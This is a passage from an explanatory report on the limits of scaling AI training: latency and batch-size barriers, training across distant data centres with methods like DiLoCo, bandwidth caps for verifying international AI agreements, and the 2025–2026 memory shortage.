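| NVLink speed between all GPUs | 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
| Both | 5 × 10³¹ FLOP |

Either improvement alone gains a factor of 5 to 20, and the two together gain more than 2,000. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph doubt that delays can shrink by much more than a factor of ten with anything like present technology, because a tenfold cut would already bring them within a few times the delay of a chip's own memory. Their simulation is also optimistic because it assumes that GPUs never fail and that all experts receive equal numbers of tokens, and it leaves out most of the work of attention.

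### Batch size and depth

Both limits grow with the square of b/L, the batch size divided by the number of layers. Doubling the batch size or halving the number of layers would allow a run four times as large. Neither quantity is a property of the hardware, and researchers know little about how far they can change either one.

A larger batch gives a more accurate estimate of the direction in which the weights should move, but extra accuracy eventually stops being useful. In 2018 Sam McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI proposed that the improvement from one update is

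maximum improvement / (1 + b₀/b)

where b₀ is the critical batch size. With a batch much smaller than b₀, doubling the batch nearly doubles the improvement, so the model needs half as many updates and the same total arithmetic. At b₀, doubling the batch raises the improvement only from 50 to 67 percent of the maximum.

The critical batch size grows as a model gets better, because it takes more examples to detect the smaller errors that remain. On this basis, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume that the critical batch size grows with the sixth root of training compute. They estimate from DeepMind's models that depth grows at almost the same rate, so the ratio of batch size to depth, b/L, stays roughly constant. They call the evidence for both growth rates weak.

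If batch size grows faster than depth, the effect compounds, because each increase in the size of the run also permits a larger batch. Researchers at DeepSeek reported in 2024 that batch size could grow with roughly the cube root of compute. Under that law, utilisation in the simulation falls at 3 × 10³³ FLOP instead of 2 × 10²⁸, and the latency limit rises to 3 × 10³⁶. A run of that size would use more energy than the world consumes in a year. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider the cube-root law rather optimistic, partly because many of DeepSeek's models had more training data than the Chinchilla rule recommends.

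#### Measurements of the critical batch size

Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, separated the effect of more data from that of a larger model. They trained models with 85 million to 1.2 billion weights and counted how many updates each needed to reach a given loss at different batch sizes. They defined the critical batch size as the batch size at which a model needs 20 percent more tokens than it does with small batches. It grew with about the 0.47th power of the model's size when they increased the data and the model together, but hardly grew when they enlarged the model and kept the data fixed. Training the same model on more data raised it about as much as increasing both, so the growth comes from the data.

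Epoch AI put this result into the simulation as b = 17.75 × D^0.47, where b is the critical batch size in tokens and D is the number of training tokens, and the fall in utilisation moved to about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP. For a 13-trillion-weight model trained on 20 tokens per weight, the formula gives a critical batch size of about 100 million tokens. But this model would need about ten thousand times as many training tokens as the largest training sets in the experiments, which had about 24 billion. With so much extrapolation, a small error in the exponent would greatly change the predicted batch size.

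Later work supports the formula at small scale. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) uses a version with a slightly larger constant, 22.91, for runs of up to 152 billion tokens, and sets batch sizes 20 percent below the result for safety. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) trained a small model on 10.4 billion tokens, for which Epoch AI's version predicts a critical size of about 900,000 tokens. The best loss hardly changed for batches of up to a million tokens and was only 0.004 worse at two million. That suggests the formula may somewhat underestimate the critical size, although this comparison measures the difference in loss rather than whether training needs 20 percent more tokens.

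A different optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into updates, could also help. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) compares a newer optimiser, Muon, with the standard one, Adam. Muon needs fewer tokens to reach the same loss, and this advantage doesn't shrink as batches grow beyond the critical size. A run with very large batches would therefore need fewer updates with Muon than with Adam. The comparison doesn't show whether Muon's critical batch size also grows faster with scale.

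#### Shallower models

Making models wider instead of deeper would help as much as larger batches. Zhang and colleagues enlarged a model from 151 million to 604 million weights in two ways, by doubling its width and by quadrupling its depth, and large batches were equally efficient in both cases. Researchers still don't have a good law for how much performance a very large model would lose by being shallow.

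Mixture-of-experts models may already have eased the problem. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion per token. The depth law from DeepMind's models predicts about 137 layers for a dense model with 671 billion weights and 63 for one with 37 billion. DeepSeek-V3 has 61. If depth depends on the number of active weights, developers can add experts without adding layers. However, each expert in a sparse model processes only a fraction of the batch, so its multiplications are smaller. In Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's simulation, sparse models on H100s reached 7 × 10²⁸ FLOP before utilisation fell, only about three times as much as dense models.

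### Is the barrier arriving on schedule?

In November 2024, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expected runs to reach the first barrier in about three years. They assumed that training compute would grow by a factor of 4.2 per year, and Epoch AI now estimates that it has grown by a factor of 5 per year since 2020. At the Epoch AI rate, a run 40 times larger than Grok 4's, or 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, would come 2.3 years after Grok 4's July 2025 release, in late 2027.

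Some undisclosed runs are probably larger than Grok 4's. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates about 10²⁷ FLOP for Anthropic's Mythos, assuming the company used the equivalent of 200,000 H100s at 8-bit precision for three months with 40 percent utilisation. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* gives 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP for the largest models of 2026 and projects 2 × 10²⁸ for 2028.

Data centres are also approaching the size needed for such a run. According to Epoch AI, the largest now has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s. In three months at 40 percent utilisation, it could perform about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP at 16 bits, or twice that at 8 bits. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

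#### Utilisation so far

Published figures show no fall in utilisation yet, but they come from much smaller runs. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B with 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP on 16,000 H100s over 72 days, which is about 40 percent of the chips' peak speed. For GPT-4, outside estimates of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP on 25,000 A100s over 90 to 100 days imply about 30 percent. Tithi and colleagues say that current systems often stay below 50 percent. The estimate for Mythos assumes 40 percent, so it can't show whether utilisation has changed.

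#### Newer hardware

Larger groups of fast-linked GPUs should raise the barrier. In the formula for T, such a group counts as one large chip. If 72 H100s formed a group instead of 8, C would be nine times larger, while d and n, which depend only on the ratio of arithmetic to bandwidth, would stay the same. The barrier would rise by a factor of 81, to nearly 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP.

Real groups of 72 contain faster GPUs, though, which cancel much of the gain. For 72 Rubin GPUs with 8-bit arithmetic and a 100 GB per second network port each, the formula gives about 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP if the chips also exchange and accumulate their results in 8 bits. If they use 16 bits for that, d and n both double, and the barrier drops 64-fold to about 8 × 10²⁷ FLOP. As with the H100 and the A100, the lower barrier would leave arithmetic capacity unused rather than slow training. Tithi and colleagues expect NVIDIA to offer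 groups of 144 or 576 GPUs by 2027, which would raise all these figures.

Training runs are therefore growing as forecast, but the forecast is less convincing about the barrier. The largest runs may reach it when predicted if they use batches of 4 million tokens and numerically cautious training. But Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that batches near 100 million tokens are possible, which would put the barrier for H100s at about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP, more than two thousand times the largest estimates for runs so far.

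#### Slower growth for other reasons

Growth in training compute may slow before runs reach the barrier. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5 times per year, so runs that grow fivefold per year must use a growing share of the world's chips or last longer. Longer runs have contributed about a third of past growth, and that contribution should end when runs reach about nine months. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each tenfold increase in a company's computing capacity adds about a year to the time needed to build it. This delay affects total capacity more directly than the size of one run, because a company can devote a larger share of its chips to training.

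In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Epoch AI's Josh You estimates that a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP takes at least 200,000 GPUs and probably more. OpenAI had about 500,000 at the time. Using around half of them for three months would have been "pretty irresponsible", in You's view, because the company also needed them for its users and experiments.

### Reinforcement learning with long outputs

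Both limits apply to pretraining, in which the model learns from existing text and can process all the tokens of a document at once. In reinforcement learning, the model first has to write an answer, which a program or another model then scores. The model writes this answer by decoding, so it produces the tokens one after another.

Training is much slower when each update must wait for the model to generate a long answer. At 50 tokens per second, an answer of 100,000 tokens takes 33 minutes, so three months would allow only about 3,900 updates, compared with 2.2 billion at the latency limit for pretraining. At 500 tokens per second, there would be time for 39,000. A developer can generate many answers in parallel, which increases the arithmetic per update, but this helps only as long as the model learns more from the larger batch.

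Developers can also reduce the waiting by letting the chips that generate answers continue with slightly outdated weights while others calculate the update, although answers from weights that are too old are worse for training. The cluster also needs groups of chips with enough memory for the model and its KV caches, as it would for serving users. The more of a training run consists of reinforcement learning, the more its speed depends on memory bandwidth and latency during decode.

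### Latency among the limits for 2030

Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* asks how large a run will be feasible by the end of the decade. It allows runs of two to nine months and considers four constraints separately:

| Constraint | Largest run it allows by 2030 |
|---|---|
| Power at one site (1 to 5 gigawatts) | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
| Power across several sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP |
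| Supply of chips | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ FLOP |
| Training data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² FLOP |
| Latency | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² FLOP |

Together, these give an estimate of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Epoch AI expects power to become the limit first, then chips, and calls latency a distant constraint.

Its latency limit is close to Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's, despite very different assumptions. In one calculation, a nine-month run with batches of 60 million tokens, a rumoured batch size for GPT-4, could train a model with 700 trillion weights, using 6 × 10³¹ FLOP. The batch is 15 times larger than Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's and the run is three times longer, but the delay per layer is 120 microseconds instead of 36, and the figures imply about 850 layers instead of 100. These differences nearly cancel out, so the model can have about 1.6 times as many weights as theirs.

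That calculation applies to exchanges within a server. If the exchanges have to pass through several levels of network switches, the delay rises with the number of servers. For a cluster of 300 million H100s, Epoch AI calculates about 50 microseconds per multiplication and exchange, which lowers the limit to 7 × 10³⁰ FLOP. More direct connections between servers would avoid much of this delay but make the network more complex.

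The four constraints do not include the earlier fall in utilisation, although Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expect it on H100s at a tenth of the estimated 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. If they are right, it will worsen the shortages of power and chips. Halving utilisation doubles the number of chips needed to finish on time but does not halve the power each chip uses, because the memory and the network are still working.

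## Training one model across distant data centres

If power is the first limit on training runs, as Epoch AI expects, developers can get around it by spreading a run across several sites. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* considers a 10-gigawatt cluster, which training could need by the end of the decade. No single power plant in the United States produces that much. Smaller amounts are easier to find, because utilities build the grid for peak demand and some plants stand idle for most of the year. One gas plant in Maryland has about 800 megawatts to spare. Utilities also take over 55 months to connect customers who request more than 200 megawatts.

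*Multi-Datacenter Training* (Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros, 2024) argued that power, permits and construction times were pushing single-site training towards its limits. Engineers at Meta give much the same reason for spreading their training runs across data centres.

### What one exchange costs

Developers usually choose data parallelism between sites, because splitting each layer across sites (tensor parallelism) would take too long. Light takes about 5 milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometres through fibre, or 10 for the round trip. Llama 405B has 126 layers, and tensor parallelism requires about four exchanges per layer for each update. At 10 milliseconds each, the 504 exchanges would add at least 5 seconds to an update that took Meta about 6.

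With data parallelism, sites need to exchange gradients only once per update. Each site first adds up the gradients from its own chips, so a link between two sites carries one number per weight in each direction, regardless of how many chips each site has. For a trillion weights at two bytes each, that is 2 TB. The transfer takes 0.16 seconds at 100 terabits per second, 16 seconds at 1 terabit and almost four and a half hours at 1 gigabit. The 10-millisecond round trip adds a significant delay only on the fastest of these links.

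If an update takes 6 seconds, the fast link adds about 3 percent to the training time, even if every chip sits idle during the exchange. Over the 1-gigabit link, a three-month run could complete only about 500 updates.

### Keeping distant sites in step

Epoch AI works through an extreme case, in which a training run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP is split among data centres beside 23 gas plants in the eastern United States. The sites are joined by 4,800 kilometres of fibre. They train a mixture-of-experts model with 72 trillion weights for 100 days, on batches of 1.1 billion tokens, which leaves 4.8 seconds for each update. Neighbouring sites need a link of 6 petabits per second to finish each exchange in about 0.22 seconds, including 0.024 seconds for signals to travel along the fibre. The run would take less than 5 percent longer than it would at one site.

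Six petabits per second is 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a transatlantic cable. Even so, Epoch AI estimates that the network would cost $410 million, compared with $90 billion for the buildings and $150 billion for the servers. At ten times that cost, the network would still be less than 2 percent of the total.

The batch size is the least certain part of this plan, because Epoch AI extrapolates it from much smaller runs. DeepSeek-V3 used batches of at most 63 million tokens. At that size, the hypothetical run would need an update every 0.27 seconds. The exchange would then add about 80 percent to the training time unless the chips could keep computing during it.

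Sites can, to a large extent, exchange gradients while they are still calculating others, because the backward pass produces those of the last layers first. NVIDIA tested this kind of overlap by training the 340-billion-parameter model Nemotron-4 340B across two data centres that Epoch AI says were 1,000 kilometres apart. The round trip took 21 milliseconds, about twice the minimum for that distance. Utilisation was 49 percent, compared with 51 percent at a single site. The sites still combined every update, so the model should have learned as well as it would have at one site. NVIDIA has a commercial interest in the result because it sells networking equipment for such systems, but a loss this small is expected from the arithmetic.

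#### Meta's runs

*ScaleAcross Explorer* (Li, Golden and colleagues, 2026) describes much larger runs at Meta over shorter distances. Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,000 GPUs in one building, but since Llama 4 it has used more than 100,000 GPUs in several buildings. The GPUs can send three to eight times as much data as the links between buildings can carry. This causes little trouble because only 11 percent of the traffic leaves a building. The buildings are also close together, so 99 percent of messages between them arrive within 85 microseconds, compared with 40 microseconds inside a building.

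Meta wants to train on millions of GPUs, some in regions more than 200 kilometres apart. To prepare, its engineers connected small clusters through spools of fibre up to 500 kilometres long and restricted the bandwidth between the clusters. The best way to divide a model depended on its type. When the GPUs could send 16 times as much as the link could carry, data parallelism between sites was 28 percent faster than pipeline parallelism for a dense model with 17 billion weights. For a 40-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model with 128 experts, pipeline parallelism was 49 percent faster. Every extra expert adds gradients for data parallelism to exchange, but a pipeline sends only activations, whose size doesn't depend on the number of experts.

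Longer links also lose more data. Meta's links between regions lose packets more than 20 times as often as the network inside a building. Under the usual protocol, the sender then resends the lost packet and everything after it. On a 400-gigabit-per-second connection with a 10-millisecond round trip, that can be 500 MB.

#### Links that companies are building

Google trained Gemini 2.5 across several nearby buildings, according to Epoch AI. In 2026 it introduced Virgo, a network that lets it use a whole campus as one system (Tom's Hardware, *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters past single data centers*). Microsoft plans to train across distant regions of its cloud. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis says Microsoft has signed contracts worth more than $10 billion with fibre companies (Transformer, *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*).

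Smaller companies can buy such links too. DriveNets (2026), which makes networking software, announced in July that it had connected two GPU sites 84 kilometres apart at 111 terabits per second for the cloud provider WhiteFiber. At that speed, the sites could exchange the gradients of a trillion-parameter model in 0.14 seconds.

Failures may be harder to handle than distance. In RCR Wireless' *Scale-up, scale-out, scale-across take centerstage at OFC* (2026), the Oracle engineer Kannan Raj describes a "tyranny of large numbers". With millions of links, some are always failing, and a single failure can force a large run to restart from its last saved state.

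### Exchanging updates less often

Sites without fast links can communicate less often. DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication, is a training method that Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, developed at Google DeepMind. It works as follows:

1. Every site starts with the same weights and its own share of the training text.
2. Each site trains alone for a fixed number of steps, using an ordinary optimiser.
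3. Each site subtracts its new weights from the old ones and sends out the difference.
4. The sites average these differences. A second optimiser treats the average as if it were a gradient and updates the shared weights.
5. Every site copies the new shared weights and returns to step 2.

Suppose a weight starts at 1.00 and ends the local steps at 0.90 at one site and 0.94 at another. Plain averaging would lower it by 0.08, to 0.92. DiLoCo's second optimiser has momentum, so it also adds part of the movement from earlier rounds. If those rounds also lowered the weight, the weight ends up below 0.92. Momentum gives a much better model than plain averaging.

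Taking 500 local steps reduces the total traffic 500-fold, but all the remaining traffic comes at once. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025) spreads it out by dividing the weights into fragments and exchanging them at different times. Training continues during each exchange, and the sites apply the result a few steps late. They can also compress the differences from 16 bits per weight to 4. The average bandwidth that a site needs in each direction is then

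weights × bits per weight / (local steps × time per step)

Sending 4 bits for each of a trillion weights once every 100 local steps, at 6 seconds per step, takes an average of about 6.7 gigabits per second. Sending 16-bit gradients after every step would take 400 times as much bandwidth.

#### How well it works

In the original experiments, eight workers communicated 500 times less than in ordinary training and produced an equally good model, though it had only 150 million weights. In the *OpenDiLoCo* (2024) replication, the model learned more slowly than the stronger baseline at first and caught up only at the end, after 88,000 steps. In a test with 1.1 billion weights, OpenDiLoCo did slightly worse than ordinary training when it used 125 local steps, and worse still when it used 500.

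The largest model in these tests had 107 billion weights. The decentralised-AI company 0G reports that a variant called DiLoCoX trained it 357 times faster than ordinary data parallelism over a simulated 1-gigabit link. But the final loss was 7.7 percent higher, which is a large gap for a language model, and the run lasted only 4,000 steps. The test shows that the software can handle a model of this size, but it is weak evidence of the quality of a full training run.

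Ordinary DiLoCo also has to wait for the slowest site at every exchange. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* tries to reduce this weakness, and *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) goes further by letting every site train at its own pace. A central server collects fragments from whichever sites are ready, waits briefly for late ones and gives more weight to sites that have processed more text. In a test with chips of different speeds, removing the brief wait lowered the average score on image tasks from about 37 percent to 26 percent.

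They used this method to train a 5-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens, with the chips split into eight independent groups. The model averaged 69.8 percent on text benchmarks, compared with 70.1 percent for one trained the ordinary way. Models with up to 9 billion parameters also matched ordinary training. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) had already found that the original DiLoCo improves predictably as models grow.

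*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports a simulated bandwidth requirement of 0.84 gigabits per second across eight data centres, compared with 198 for ordinary data parallelism. Google also trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Training was more than 20 times as fast as conventional training over the same kind of link.

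For a company with fast links, resistance to failures may be the better reason to use the method. If each chip fails once a year, a cluster of 1.2 million chips has a failure about every 26 seconds. In simulations of such a cluster, eight independent groups spent 88 percent of their time on useful work. Ordinary data parallelism managed 58 percent when it could continue without the failed chips. (Google's announcement compares the 88 percent with 27, but that figure is for a system that has to stop and wait.)

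### The price of distance

Distance between data centres seems to increase the time and money needed for frontier training more than it limits the size of a run. Epoch AI estimates that in 2030, the available power would allow a training run almost seven times larger across several sites than at one. Its 10-gigawatt example suggests that using several sites would take a few percent more time and add slightly to the construction budget. The main technical requirements are large batches, enough fibre between sites, and enough chips at each site to hold the whole model or many consecutive layers of it.

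This applies to companies that own their links. For companies that rent them, *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* (2026) cites measurements in which moving data between continents cost more than the machines, and an analysis in which data-parallel training slowed sharply across cloud regions.

Even with good links, Epoch AI expects companies to build the largest single sites they can and to spread out only when they have to. Several sites mean more permits, more points of failure and more complicated software. A future training method might also need more communication than long links can provide. Reinforcement learning, however, suits distant sites fairly well, because the model's answers are small enough to send over long distances.

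Frontier developers will probably pay for more bandwidth before they accept DiLoCo's changes to training. Li and colleagues at Meta consider only methods that leave the mathematics of training unchanged, so that engineers tuning and debugging the model don't have another possible cause of errors to consider.

DiLoCo matters more to groups that have no private fibre. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes one organisation using several sites from many parties pooling their chips, and low bandwidth is a much bigger obstacle for those who pool chips. Epoch AI finds that training over the internet has grown about 20-fold per year and could technically work at frontier scale, but it thinks these groups are unlikely to gather enough chips for a frontier run this decade.

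### Limiting bandwidth to verify an agreement

Methods like DiLoCo could make an international limit on AI training harder to enforce, because a developer could hide a large run in many small data centres. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that operators divide their chips into pods with fast links inside and a very slow link to the outside. The slow link could still carry text to and from users, but it could hardly carry the much larger gradients needed to train a model with other pods. Inspectors would check the cables and switches through visits and cameras, without seeing the operator's code, weights or data.

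Their example uses Llama 3.1 405B and pods of 128 H100s:

| What the pod does | Data per second in each direction | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training with other pods | 131 GB | 812 GB of gradients every 6.2 seconds |
| Distributed training | 13.1 MB | 100 times fewer exchanges, each compressed 100-fold |
| Suggested cap | 125 KB | 1 megabit per second |
| Serving users | 85 KB | 40,000 input tokens per second at 17 bits each |

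The cap would make distributed training take about 100 times as long. It would also stretch the time to load the model into a pod to 75 days, so the operator would need a switch that restores full speed from time to time, perhaps every 48 hours. A cheating developer could exchange updates at these moments. But at 6.2 seconds per step, each pod would run about 28,000 steps on its own between exchanges, and DiLoCo's published successes used at most 500.

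Scher and Thiergart stress that the numbers are only an illustration. They multiply two 100-fold savings from different experiments, and the compression result is from fine-tuning, which is easier than training a model from scratch. Later methods may need less bandwidth than they assume, but tests of Decoupled DiLoCo suggest that their combined 10,000-fold saving is generous for now. In those tests, 4-bit compression worked but 2-bit compression did too much damage, and the whole method reduced bandwidth by a factor of about 240. A government determined to cheat might accept a worse model, though.

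The pods could also use pipeline parallelism, in which they would exchange activations. The cap would allow about 12 tokens per second, or 1,250 with 100-fold compression. Meta trained Llama at 2,000 times the compressed rate.

Faster serving makes it harder to choose a cap because it narrows the gap between the data rates of serving and training. At the speed AMD reported in the result mentioned earlier, 5,370 output tokens per second per GPU for a trillion-parameter model, a pod of 128 GPUs would output 1.5 MB per second, or 12 times the cap. Under the same assumptions as in the table, distributed training of a trillion-parameter model would need about 32 MB per second, so the gap would be about 20-fold instead of 150-fold. Compressing the text would widen it again, and Scher and Thiergart expect that operators could compress tokens far below 17 bits. Images and video are harder to accommodate,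 and pods that produce them might need separate supervision.

The cap also does not stop a pod from training a model alone. At 40 percent utilisation, 128 H100s can perform about 4 × 10²³ FLOP in three months, roughly a thousandth of Grok 4's training run. Hidden radio links are another risk, because even a 5G phone's 500 megabits per second would be 500 times the cap. Inspectors might therefore have to require a radio-blocking metal enclosure around each pod.

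The cap could weaken further if developers shift most of their computation to generating synthetic text for later training, because a pod can do that work while it appears to serve users. Reinforcement learning would be harder to hide, because the pods need new weights after each round and could load them only when the switch restores full speed.

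## The memory shortage of 2025 and 2026

Since 2025, the world's manufacturers have not made enough memory for data centres. The contract price of a 16-gigabit DDR5 chip rose from $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 in September 2026, according to TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets as demand for AI data centers drives 369% year-over-year*. That is a rise from $4.35 to $24 per gigabyte.

HBM ran short first, because accelerators need so much of it to serve models. In late 2025 the shortage spread to ordinary DRAM. The market research firm TrendForce attributes this to the growing use of AI models, which led cloud companies to order general-purpose servers as well as AI servers. It estimates that contract prices for ordinary DRAM rose by 45 to 50 percent in the last quarter of 2025 (Evertiq, *Price rally lifts 4Q25 DRAM revenue 29.4% QoQ*, 2026). It first forecast a rise of 55 to 60 percent for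 the next quarter, then raised the forecast to 90 to 95 percent (Evertiq, *DRAMpocalypse*, 2026), which would nearly triple the price over the two quarters.

AI agents added to the demand, since they rely more on ordinary CPU servers. Counterpoint Research, another market research firm, finds that AI data centres used to have four GPUs for every CPU and now have two, according to ITHome's *Counterpoint：三季度全球 DRAM 营收逼近 2000 亿美元，同比大增 369% 实现超级周期*. Counterpoint puts DRAM revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at just under $200 billion, almost five times the figure a year earlier. Manufacturers shipped only about 4 percent more bits than in the previous quarter. HBM revenue nearly doubled, but its share of DRAM revenue fell because revenue from ordinary memory grew even faster.

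### Three bits for one

Micron says a bit of HBM takes up about three times as much silicon wafer as a bit of ordinary DRAM, according to Sharma (2026), in *How AI boom is exhausting memory supply, sending RAM prices soaring*. The lower density of HBM chips accounts for nearly a factor of two. Faulty dies and failed stacks probably account for much of the rest.

Suppose a manufacturer that makes 100 units of ordinary memory moves a tenth of its wafers to HBM. It now makes 90 units of ordinary memory and 3.3 of HBM. Buyers of ordinary memory lose 10 units, AI companies gain 3.3, and total output falls by almost 7 percent.

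HBM has sometimes been less profitable than ordinary memory. In autumn 2026, Counterpoint put the average price of all DRAM at $1.90 per gigabit and said HBM4 was heading towards $4. The wafer area for one gigabit of HBM4 could instead yield three gigabits of ordinary memory, worth about $5.70, without the cost of stacking. Manufacturers therefore have reason to charge more for HBM, and TrendForce thinks its contract price could rise by another 70 to 140 percent in 2027 (udn's *TrendForce：記憶體占主要 CSP 資本支出比重將高達68%*). Even at $4 per gigabit, the 288 GB in a Rubin GPU would cost about $9,200. The HBM for one copy of a ten-trillion-weight model would cost $320,000, compared with the $90,000 calculated earlier from 2024 prices.

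### Few producers and slow factories

Three companies make most of the world's DRAM. Counterpoint puts Samsung's share of DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026 at 38 percent, SK hynix's at 29, Micron's at 21 and Chinese company CXMT's at 9, according to The Korea Times' *Samsung retains top spots in global DRAM market in Q3* (2026). The three largest also have nearly all of the HBM market, according to second-quarter figures in Gray's *Korea's Stock Market Crashed $1 Trillion*.

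A new memory factory costs $15 billion to $20 billion and takes several years to start operating, according to CSIS's *AI Has a Memory Problem*. I-Connect007's *Memory Industry to Maintain Cautious CapEx in 2026* reports that TrendForce expected extra investment in 2026 to add very little to that year's bit output because existing factories had little cleanroom space for more machines.

Manufacturers also had a recent reason to be careful. In early 2023 the industry had 31 weeks of unsold memory, according to TechInsights' *The Chip Insider®*, and Micron was cutting 15 percent of its workforce. By the third quarter of 2026, Samsung and SK hynix had less than ten days' worth, according to the South Korean broker KB Securities, cited in Kim's *AI spending surge could trigger unprecedented memory chip shortage, KB Securities warns*.

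The main new factories will open over several years. SK hynix expects to complete one in Yongin in February 2027, and Samsung's fifth factory at Pyeongtaek should open in 2028 or later. Micron expects the first wafers from a new plant in Idaho in mid-2027, but its New York plant will not open until after 2030, according to Blaze Media's *Smartphone and laptop prices are rising. Here's why they won't stop*. Installing equipment and increasing production take time, so TrendForce's *Diverging Memory Market Outlook in 2027 as DRAM Supply Remains Tight* (2026) forecasts no substantial output from new capacity before 2028.

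### How large is the gap?

Estimates of the shortfall differ widely. TrendForce estimated it at 1 to 2 percent of DRAM demand in 2026 and expected the gap to widen in 2027. Chey Tae-won, chairman of the group that controls SK hynix, said in March 2026 that the supply of wafers was more than 20 percent below demand (Tom's Hardware's *SK Group chairman says memory chip shortage will last until 2030*). According to a Nikkei Asia report in April, supply would meet only about 60 percent of demand by the end of 2027.

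Part of the difference may come from the price at which each estimate measures demand. When the price of memory rises fivefold, some buyers buy less or none, which brings demand close to what factories can supply. A gap of 1 or 2 percent at today's prices could be 20 percent or more at the prices of early 2025.

The 60 percent figure is also hard to interpret. *Memory Makers Only Expect To Meet 60% Of Demand* (Chee, 2026) applies it to memory in general, while *Chipmakers on track to meet only 60% of AI memory demand* (Maruccia) applies it to HBM. Maruccia adds that output would have to grow by about 12 percent a year for two years to close the gap, and that Counterpoint expects growth of about 7.5 percent. After two years, that difference would leave output about 8 percent too low. Meeting only 60 percent of demand implies a 40 percent shortfall, which makes more sense for HBM alone.

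### Contracts and budgets

Large customers have responded by buying years ahead. By January 2026, Micron and SK hynix had sold their entire output for the year. In August, Tom's Hardware relayed a report that all three manufacturers had sold their HBM through 2027. SK hynix said in October that long-term agreements covered more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028 (Ganglani, 2026, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*).

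Memory has also taken a growing share of what AI companies spend. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar; DRAM and NAND Flash to Account for 68%* (2026) and KB Securities both estimate this share, while Gartner (2026) gives memory's share of the whole chip market:

| Memory as a share of | Estimate by | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large cloud companies' capital spending | TrendForce, August 2026 | – | 47% | 68% |
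| AI infrastructure investment | KB Securities, September 2026 | 14% | 40% | 57% |
| All semiconductor revenue | Gartner, August 2026 | 27% | 54% | 55% |

KB Securities has an interest in these figures, because in the same analysis it argued that Samsung and SK hynix shares were far too cheap. TrendForce's forecast for 2027 is higher still. It expects cloud companies' capital spending to grow by 50 percent that year, but its forecast implies, strangely, that their spending on everything except memory would fall. For every $100 they spend in 2026, $47 goes to memory and $53 to everything else. In 2027 they would spend $150, with $102 going to memory and only $48 to processors, buildings, power equipment and the rest.

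TrendForce's 68 percent is also hard to reconcile with Gartner's total. KB Securities expects the largest cloud companies to invest $1.3 trillion in AI infrastructure in 2027, and 68 percent of that is $884 billion. Gartner forecasts worldwide memory spending of $1,076 billion that year, which would leave $192 billion for all other buyers, including the makers of phones, PCs and cars. The same calculation leaves them more than twice as much in 2026. The forecasters may count different companies and kinds of spending, but 68 percent looks too high. The rise from 2025 to 2026 is more credible because prices have already gone up.

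### Less memory in each machine

NVIDIA had planned 1 TB of HBM for its next accelerator, Rubin Ultra. In August 2026, The Information reported that NVIDIA was testing versions with 192 and 256 GB, both less than the current Rubin has. TrendForce said that NVIDIA was considering eight-layer stacks as well as the planned twelve-layer ones (udn, *集邦：2027年DRAM供給持續緊張 輝達評估下調Rubin Ultra HBM配置*). By September, NVIDIA was reportedly moving towards eight layers (Wang, 2026, *Nvidia reportedly shifts Rubin Ultra toward 8-high HBM as memory costs rise*).

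A stack of eight 24-gigabit dies holds 24 GB and a stack of eight 32-gigabit dies holds 32 GB, so eight stacks would hold 192 or 256 GB. Removing layers reduces capacity but not bandwidth, while removing whole stacks reduces both. Using eight layers instead of twelve also lets a company supply memory for one and a half times as many GPUs from the same number of dies.

With less memory per GPU, very large models have to be split across more GPUs, which requires more communication between them. The ten-trillion-weight model would need 53 GPUs with 192 GB each instead of about 10 with 1 TB each. One NVIDIA customer nevertheless told The Information that memory per GPU was not a top concern.

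NVIDIA has also halved the memory attached to the CPUs in its next Vera Rubin modules, and some cloud companies are considering using less HBM in the chips they design. TrendForce adds that high prices encourage the development of chips with a model's architecture hardwired into the circuits.

There is less evidence that the shortage has stopped AI projects outright. Ellis reports in *The global memory shortage* that standard DRAM takes more than 40 weeks to deliver and that data-centre projects are taking longer. However, Ellis gives no figures for the project delays and manages a company that sells services to data centres. TrendForce expects cloud companies' capital spending almost to double in 2026, though some of the increase pays for higher prices rather than more machines.

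The clearest case of memory limiting accelerator production is in China, to which the United States has banned HBM exports since December 2024. Huawei can make more than 800,000 Ascend 910C accelerators per year but ships far fewer because it lacks HBM, according to OhmyNews' *'삼전닉스' 고점은 어디일까?* (2026). Export controls are the main cause of Huawei's shortage, so the case shows how much accelerators depend on HBM but provides little evidence about the worldwide shortage.

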